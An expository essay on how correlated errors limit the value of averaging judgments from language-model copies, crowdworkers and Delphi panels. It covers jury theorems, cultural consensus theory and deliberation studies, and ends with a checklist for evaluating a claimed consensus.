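Averaging helps when judges make different mistakes. Suppose the true answer to a question is 100, and a model's answers scatter around 150 with a standard deviation of 20. The average of 50 copies' answers will be close to 150, give or take about 3, so the extra copies make a wrong answer look precise. Giving the copies roles such as "economist" may change the scatter or shift the average a little, but every role draws on the same training.

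*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found this pattern in rough numerical estimates. After the researchers subtracted the average error on each question, the remaining errors of a model's copies were nearly uncorrelated. Averaging the copies' estimates can remove those remaining errors, but not the model's average error on that question.

Using different models helps less than one might hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared 568 forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. It cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The cost of such correlation can be calculated. If *k* judges have errors of equal variance *σ*² and every pair has correlation *ρ*, the variance of their average is

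*σ*² (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) / *k*.

The average of *n* independent judges has variance *σ*²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*).

| Panel | Correlation of errors | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| 3 language models | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| 50 language models | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| 3 people | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| 50 people | 0.2 | 4.6 |

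*n* never exceeds 1/*ρ*, no matter how many judges join. People also share biases, so 50 people are equivalent to far fewer than 50 independent judges, but on these figures they are still equivalent to several times as many as 50 models are.

It is unclear how much an organiser gains by choosing models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more alike among models from the same developer and among more accurate models. In the study of numerical estimates, however, models of the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others. If more accurate models make similar errors, a panel of them might contain less independent judgment than a panel of less accurate ones.

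A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put multiple-choice questions to 15 models. Their majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so they often outvoted those that were right.

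### Simulated panels and human judgments

All these correlations depend on a known answer, which moral questions lack. Researchers can still compare models' moral judgments with people's. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, leading models agreed with each other about the reasons for a verdict much more than they agreed with human annotators. The overlap between people and models was lowest for principles of duty, at 0.235, where 1 means both selected exactly the same principles. A panel of models might therefore look unanimous in both its verdict and its reasons while leaving out the reasons most people would give.

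A model's average ratings can also differ from people's when it ranks situations as they do. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study that compared two OpenAI models' ratings of 60 situations with the average ratings of 940 people. The models' ratings rose and fell with people's but differed clearly in 52 situations. The models tended to rate good acts as better than people did and bad acts as worse. A simulated panel with that tendency could push an act that people find only mildly wrong past a consensus threshold.

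Groups of models that discuss a question also behave differently from human groups. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, took 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle and built a matching group of models for each, with every model starting from one participant's first answer. In the two fairest comparisons, the model groups reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups, and their consensus did not predict accuracy. The puzzle had a correct answer, so the gap might be different for moral questions. Discussion may also shift moral verdicts in one direction. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports, as its title indicates, that groups of models lean further than single models towards whatever produces the most total benefit.

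Models may be more useful to a human panel as a source of arguments than as extra voters. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) describes one such arrangement, in which AI supports a small panel of senior experts, and compares the experts' reasoning with the AI's. If a model produces a consideration about the dying patient that none of the panellists had raised, they can judge it on its merits, regardless of how many copies of the model would have produced the same one.

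## What a label average and a Delphi consensus each show

Suppose 80% of a group of crowdworkers and 80% of a panel of ethicists call the same act wrong. If the crowdworkers judged separately and the ethicists had read each other's reasons, the two percentages measure different kinds of agreement. The table compares five of the cases from earlier sections.

| | Norm Bank rules | Difficult questions from Ask Delphi | RAND's almanac questions | Dutch euthanasia statements | *MoReBench* criteria |
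|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Crowdworkers | Crowdworkers | University students | Medical, ethical and legal experts | Experts in moral philosophy |
| Judges per item | One, for at least three-quarters of the rules | Five | A whole group, for example 23 or 30 | Up to 26 | Two |
| Rounds | One | One | Two or more | Three | One, then a review |
| Feedback | None | None | Median and quartiles | Level of agreement | Reviewer sees the first expert's list |
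| Exchange of reasons | None | None | In a few experiments | All arguments, unedited | None beyond the list |
| Can judges revise their own answers? | No | No | Yes | Yes | No, but the reviewer can edit the first expert's list |
| Treatment of dissent | Usually nobody else judges the rule | Majority wins; separate results for unanimous items | Quartiles show the spread | Percentages by profession, with counterarguments | Reviewer's edits, then a check by the researchers |
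| Question that the result answers | What did one worker think of this act? | What do most of five workers think? | What number does the group give after seeing its own median? | How many of these experts agree after reading each other's arguments? | What do two experts want good reasoning to mention? |

Every question in the last row is descriptive. There are plausible reasons to think such a procedure also tends towards correct moral judgments. People who judge separately may make different mistakes, which cancel out in an average, and people who exchange reasons may correct each other's mistakes.

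### Why a thousand labels can count as ten

Suppose 1,000 crowdworkers rate, from 0 to 10, how acceptable it is for a doctor to withhold a grim prognosis. For the sake of the arithmetic, suppose there is a correct rating and each worker's answer is typically 3 points away from it. Part of that error is individual, such as from a hasty reading or a bad experience with a doctor. The rest is shared, because the workers read the same short description and grew up with similar rules. Averaging the ratings removes the individual error but not the shared error.

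Let *r* be the correlation between any two workers' errors, which in this simple case is the common part's share of the error variance. As with the earlier panels of language models, the number of independent judges that *n* equally reliable workers are worth is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (2009), trace this formula to a 1985 analysis of expert advice by Clemen and Winkler.

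At an invented *r* of 0.1, the 1,000 workers are equivalent to about 10 independent judges, and their average is typically off by 0.95 points. Treating them as independent would give an expected error of only 0.09 points. The first 100 workers are already equivalent to 9.2 independent judges, so the other 900 add very little, and even a million workers would be equivalent to slightly less than 10. With the same *r*, a panel of 15 does nearly as well as the crowd with 1.5% of the people. It is equivalent to about 6 independent judges, and its typical error is 1.2 points.

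To improve its average, a project should therefore look for people whose mistakes differ from those of its existing judges. Broomell and Budescu describe Hogarth's 1978 finding that adding experts who lower the group's average correlation can be more valuable than adding those with the best individual records. In a pool as narrow as the Norm Bank's, one careful worker from another country might improve the average more than a hundred workers similar to the existing ones.

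Human experts' judgments can be highly correlated too. In one study that Broomell and Budescu cite, 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages the magazine would sell each year, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These are correlations between forecasts, not between their errors, so they are high partly because good forecasts all rise and fall with the true values. Hogarth's version of the calculation uses this kind of correlation, though, and it shows that averaging the 13 forecasts improves on one typical forecast only as much as averaging 1.6 uncorrelated forecasts would.

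Ignoring the correlation can change a study's conclusion. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten AI judges, with an error correlation of 0.21, choose the better of two answers. They then drew many sets of 100 pairs. They found a significant preference in 79% of the sets when they treated all 1,000 votes in a set as separate observations, but in only 52% when they treated each pair as one observation. A labelling project that collects ten labels per item and reports the total number of labels as its sample size makes the same mistake.

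The formula misses bias that all judges share equally, a limit that matters a lot for morality. Researchers estimate *r* by checking whether judges err in the same direction on the same items, relative to each judge's average error. If every worker rates every act one point too harshly, that bias disappears from the calculation. The remaining errors could be uncorrelated, and the formula would then count 1,000 workers as 1,000 judges, although their average would still be a point too harsh. Broomell and Budescu assume unbiased judges in their model for simplicity. A moral prejudice that affects a whole culture's judgments to the same degree could violate that assumption without affecting *r*.

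The effective number also describes averages better than votes. Hossain and colleagues warn that it does not predict how often a majority will be right, which depends on the pattern of shared errors as well as their amount. When mistakes are concentrated in a small group of judges, the average correlation can fall even as majority decisions become less reliable. For example, a few prolific crowdworkers might share a harsh view of borrowing money from friends. This would have little effect on the average correlation across the whole pool, but those workers could decide most of the close votes about loans.

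The value of 0.1 only illustrates the arithmetic. It is not an estimate for the Norm Bank, because nobody has correct answers to check its labels against.

### What feedback does to the arithmetic

In a Delphi study, *r* normally rises between rounds because panellists see the same summary and move towards it. If *r* rises from 0.1 to 0.6, a panel of 15 drops from the equivalent of about 6 independent judges to about 1.6. This drop doesn't necessarily mean that feedback has made the panel worse, because the effective number compares the panel's average with a single member, and feedback also changes each member's judgments.

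Suppose every panellist moves two-thirds of the way towards the panel's mean and nobody learns anything. The mean doesn't change, so its typical error is still 1.2 points. Each member's typical error falls from 3 points to about 1.5, but the correlation between members' errors rises from 0.1 to about 0.6. The members' answers now provide much less independent evidence, because each mostly repeats the group's view.

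An outsider who looks only at the last round can easily overestimate the precision of the panel's mean. Before feedback, the ratings have a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. Treating the panellists as independent gives a typical error of 0.7 points for their mean, but the true figure is 1.2. After feedback, the standard deviation is slightly below 1 point and the same calculation gives 0.25, so the mean looks three times as precise even though it has not changed. When panellists reach agreement through feedback, their fifteen signatures on a final statement should therefore not count as fifteen independent opinions.

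Even first-round agreement does not always indicate accuracy, though the two went together among RAND's students. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) examined expert forecasts whose outcomes later became known, and concluded that agreement among experts did not predict how well a panel performed. RAND's almanac result may depend on the kind of question, or on students having less shared training than specialists.

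A Delphi consensus can still be worth more than a first-round average if the exchange of reasons corrects errors. Suppose the panel's mean rating for withholding the prognosis is 5, and 12 of the 15 members have overlooked a line in the case description where the patient asks to know. One of the others points it out, and the mean drops to 3. If the request does count that heavily against withholding, the exchange has corrected an error that averaging more first-round ratings would not have removed, because most members shared it.

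The same drop could happen for a bad reason, for example if a panellist wrote, confidently and wrongly, that the law forbids any delay, and the others believed it. The final mean and the level of agreement would be the same in both cases. Readers can tell the cases apart only if they know what arguments the panellists exchanged, so a Delphi report that gives percentages without those arguments leaves out the main evidence for its result.

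### When a majority is likely to be right

The French mathematician Condorcet published the classic argument for trusting majorities in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that it applies when a group votes on two alternatives, one of which is correct, and each voter independently has the same better-than-half chance of being right. Under those conditions, the majority's chance of being right increases with each pair of voters added to an odd-numbered group and approaches certainty as the group grows.

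If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 15 is right 79% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the figures are 21% and 2%. A larger vote therefore amplifies the voters' tendency to be right or wrong. Anyone who cites Condorcet's jury theorem in favour of crowd labels must first argue that a typical worker is right about the question more often than not.

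Crowdworkers do not meet the independence condition just because they never see each other's answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a tempting mistake to infer independence from a lack of influence between voters. Common causes, such as shared evidence, a shared language or the same distracting noise, can still make voters right or wrong together. Learning that one worker misjudged a description makes it more likely that the description is misleading, and so that the next worker misjudged it too.

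A later version of the theorem takes this into account. Suppose that 80% of case descriptions are fair and that each worker judges 70% of these correctly. The other 20% leave out something important, and each worker judges only 30% of those correctly. A single worker is then right 62% of the time. A crowd of 101 is almost always right about the fair descriptions and almost always wrong about the others, so it is right about 80% of the time. Adding more workers can't raise that figure. Better labels would require better descriptions, for instance ones that include the flatmate's side of the story.

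*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gives an example of such dependence. Nine language models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, for example on whether one sentence followed from the other, and the majority answer of 100 human annotators was treated as correct. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models worth 2.2 independent judges. Unanimity was still good evidence in this test, since the models were right 90.9% of the time when all nine agreed, but independent judges with the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. All nine models were wrong about 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

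The theorem also requires a correct answer that exists before the group decides. That answer could be a socially constructed standard; it need not be a moral fact independent of human opinion. A panel choosing a waiting period for bereaved partners may have no such answer to discover. If several periods are equally reasonable and the clinics mainly need a common one, the panel sets the rule by choosing one, and a larger panel would be no more likely to find a correct answer.

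Jury theorems give a rough idea of how much discussion must improve people's judgment to do better than a majority vote. If 15 people are each right 55% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 65% of the time. If they instead discuss the question until they all agree, the group is only as reliable as any one member, so discussion does better than the vote only if it raises each member's reliability above 65%. For a crowd of 101, the majority vote would be right about 84% of the time, although the errors of such a large group are unlikely to be independent.

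Discussion can improve people's judgments when they hold different pieces of information, because each member can then draw on everything the group knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy conjectures that discussion usually makes members more competent, but warns that groups sometimes share misleading evidence or follow a bad opinion leader. People who already know and think the same things have little to tell each other, so a panel of ethicists from one department may gain less from three rounds than a panel of nurses, patients, lawyers and ethicists.

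### The best case for crowd labels

The conditions are much easier to satisfy when the question is descriptive. Suppose researchers want to know whether most adults in a country think that reading a partner's messages is wrong, and 60% of them do. An adult picked at random then has a 60% chance of holding the majority view. Random selection also makes the errors independent, because one respondent's answer gives no information about the next respondent's. Both of Condorcet's conditions therefore hold without any assumption about moral truth, and the theorem becomes ordinary polling theory. A single respondent's answer matches the majority view 60% of the time, the majority answer among five respondents matches it 68% of the time, and the majority answer among 101 matches it about 98% of the time.

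A Delphi panel of experts is the wrong way to measure public opinion. Even if its 26 members were a random sample of the country, their percentage would have a margin of error of about 19 points, compared with 3 for a sample of 1,000. The organisers also chose the members because they are unlike most people. Further rounds would make the panel even less representative, because its members would hear arguments that most of the public has not heard. For a legislator who wants to know how voters currently feel about euthanasia in dementia, separate answers from a good sample are better evidence than the views of any number of specialists.

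This is a strong argument for using crowds, and it supports Jiang and colleagues' stated aim of modelling descriptive judgments, but it applies only partly to their labels. A pool of 137 workers is not a random sample of the United States, and a single label per rule matches the majority view only when that worker shares it. The set of difficult questions with five judgments each is better, although if 60% of people hold a view, most of a group of five randomly chosen people will still disagree with it nearly a third of the time.

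Anthropologists have a method that takes less work for some descriptive questions. Cultural consensus theory, which Romney, Weller and Batchelder set out in 1986, estimates a group's shared beliefs from people's answers to a list of related questions. The researcher doesn't need to know the answers beforehand. The method also estimates how well each person knows the culture, called cultural competence, and gives more weight to the answers of those who know it better.

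It may seem impossible to grade people without an answer key, but the agreement between pairs of people provides enough information. Suppose each person knows a certain share of the answers to some yes/no questions and guesses the rest by tossing a coin. Let *D*₁ and *D*₂ be the shares that two people know. They give the same answer whenever both know it, and half the time otherwise, so their rate of agreement is

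*m* = *D*₁*D*₂ + (1 − *D*₁*D*₂)/2.

Therefore *D*₁*D*₂ = 2*m* − 1. One pair of people gives only the product, but three people form three pairs, which give enough equations to find all three shares.

In an invented example, Ana, Ben and Carla answer a long list of questions about what is rude in their town. Ana and Ben agree on 86% of the questions, Ana and Carla on 74%, and Ben and Carla on 77%. Multiplying the shares of answers that the two people in each pair know gives 0.72, 0.48 and 0.54, respectively. Multiplying the two products that include Ana and dividing by the third gives 0.64, the square of her share, so she knows 80% of the answers. The same steps give 90% for Ben and 60% for Carla.

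Ana, Ben and Carla answer correctly 90%, 95% and 80% of the time, counting lucky guesses. If Ana and Carla call something rude and Ben does not, the odds that it is rude in their town are 9 × 4 to 19, or 36 to 19, assuming that both answers were equally likely beforehand. The majority therefore has about a 65% chance of being right, but a plain majority label would not show how close this is.

The method can work with small samples. If people know half the answers on average, 29 of them are enough to classify 95% of the questions correctly with 99.9% confidence. The standard version has three conditions, however:

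- The questions concern one topic and are about equally difficult, so that a person who knows one part of the topic also tends to know the rest.
- People answer separately, without consulting each other.
- The group has a single set of shared answers. Researchers check this with a factor analysis, which should find one dominant pattern of agreement. Newer versions can look for several subcultures.

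The Norm Bank's collection process does not fit this design because its workers mostly wrote rules about different situations, leaving few answers to compare between workers. A Delphi panel's first-round ratings would fit better if the statements covered a single topic, but the later rounds would break the condition against consulting others. The third condition excludes subjects such as abortion in a divided country, where the population is most accurately described as holding two or more sets of beliefs.

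"Competence" in this theory means knowledge of what the group believes. In a slaveholding town, an abolitionist who answered according to her own convictions would receive a low competence score, and the method would rightly give her answers little weight in describing the town's beliefs. Giving dissenters less weight makes the description more accurate, but it also reduces protection against a bias the group shares.

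### Discussion without experts

Studies in which laypeople discuss questions before giving a final answer help separate the effect of a panel's procedure from the effect of its members' expertise.

The largest of these on moral questions is by Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019), in *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*. They ran it with the audiences of two live events, a TEDx conference in Buenos Aires and a TED conference in Vancouver. The analysis covers 1,096 groups of three people in the first study and 194 in the second. In Buenos Aires, participants heard four cases:

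- A brother and sister secretly have sex once, using contraception.
- Parents smother their crying baby so that soldiers will not find and kill the whole family.
- A couple end a pregnancy in the 20th week, where this is legal and safe.
- Researchers delete an apparently self-aware computer program that has asked them not to.

Each participant privately rated how acceptable the act was, from 0 to 10, and how confident they were. The groups then had up to two minutes per case to agree on a rating, or could write an X if they did not. The organisers told them there was no advantage in reaching consensus. Afterwards, participants in Buenos Aires rated the cases privately again. The Vancouver audience judged two cases and had no final private round.

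At the start, between 34% and 56% of participants, depending on the case, chose an extreme rating of 0 or 10. Judging by the number of ratings in the analysis, nearly three-quarters of the Buenos Aires debates still ended in agreement. Groups with a wide range of ratings agreed less often, and those with a confident person in the middle agreed more often. The middle member also had the most influence on the group's rating. Navajas and colleagues call such people "confident grays" and suggest that they mediate between the extremes.

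People also changed their private ratings. Among those with extreme views, 45.5% changed their rating after a discussion, compared with 12.8% in a control group of 98 students who rated the cases twice with an unrelated quiz in between. Laypeople can therefore revise strongly held moral views within minutes of hearing someone else's. Niella and Hodges (2020), in *Polarized Moral and Political Discussions*, found that pairs who discussed a moral issue face to face reached consensus more often than other participants expected when they imagined the conversation.

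Some of the three-person groups agreed on extreme ratings, and discussion did not bring the whole audience together. In Buenos Aires, the group's average rating became more extreme in 41.1% of debates and less extreme in 42.5%. For abortion, a quarter of the groups that reached consensus settled on a rating of 1 or lower, and another quarter on 8 or higher. Across the audience, private ratings were more spread out after discussion than before in three of the four cases, including abortion, where the standard deviation rose from 3.9 to 4.2.

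These figures show why a single panel's consensus is weak evidence about what other panels would conclude. Groups of three are an extreme case, since one person with a strong view makes up a third of the group, and two minutes is very short. Panels of 25 would vary much less, but the only way to find out how much is to run a second panel, the test Dalkey proposed for value judgments.

Navajas and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their study cannot show whether discussion improved anyone's moral judgment. Participants became more confident whether or not their group agreed, although confidence rose more in groups that agreed (0.52 points) than in those that did not (0.21). People who have just agreed with two strangers about a hard case may reasonably feel surer, but participants whose groups failed to agree had less reason to.

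Studies of crowdworkers answering questions with correct answers provide evidence about accuracy. *Cicero* (2018) describes MicroTalk, an earlier system by Drapeau and colleagues. It asked workers to answer a question and justify their answers, then showed them counterarguments by other workers and let them reconsider. This is close to a small Delphi study with crowdworkers as the panel. The exchange improved individual answers, and combining it with a statistical method for weighting workers produced substantial further gains.

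Cicero let workers reply to each other over several turns, so they could answer objections. Its developers first trained the workers to write useful arguments, and report that the workers became more likely to converge on the correct answer. Because somebody could check the answers afterwards, this result distinguishes good discussion from mere conformity, which a moral debate cannot do.

Together, these studies make it likely that some of a Delphi panel's benefit comes from its procedure, and that a crowd could get the same benefit. They do not show how much expertise adds on moral questions. A direct test would give clinicians and laypeople the same statements about withholding a prognosis, and have half of each group answer once while the other half exchanged reasons. Researchers could then see whether clinicians and laypeople changed their answers in the same direction, and whether the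 reasons that persuaded them concerned facts, law or values. Even without a way to check which answers were correct, a reason that persuaded both groups would deserve more attention than one that persuaded only the clinicians.

### Checks for a claimed consensus

Imagine a hospital leaflet that claims "a consensus that doctors may delay bad news". A reader with access to the underlying study could find out what the claim means with the following checks:

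- **Number of judges for this statement.** A project's total number of labels or participants is not the number who judged this item. Copies of one language model do not count as separate judges.
- **How they came to take part.** A random sample supports a claim about a population. A hand-picked panel supports a claim about that panel, plus whatever its reasons can establish.
- **Whether the same people answered again.** If they did not, the result is a one-round average, even if the word "Delphi" is in the title.
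- **What they saw in between.** If it was only a percentage or a median, conformity could explain much of the agreement. If they saw reasons, the reader can judge whether those reasons justify the change.
- **The first-round result.** A rise from 50% to 85% needs an explanation, which might be a good argument, a change of wording or the loss of dissenters between rounds.
- **The consensus threshold and who counted.** The organisers should have set the threshold in advance, and should say how many people abstained or dropped out.
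- **What became of the dissenters' arguments.** If the report does not include any, nobody outside the panel can tell whether the majority answered them.
- **What exactly they agreed on.** The panel may have agreed that a delay is sometimes permissible, that the law allows it, or only that the statement was clear enough to keep in the questionnaire.
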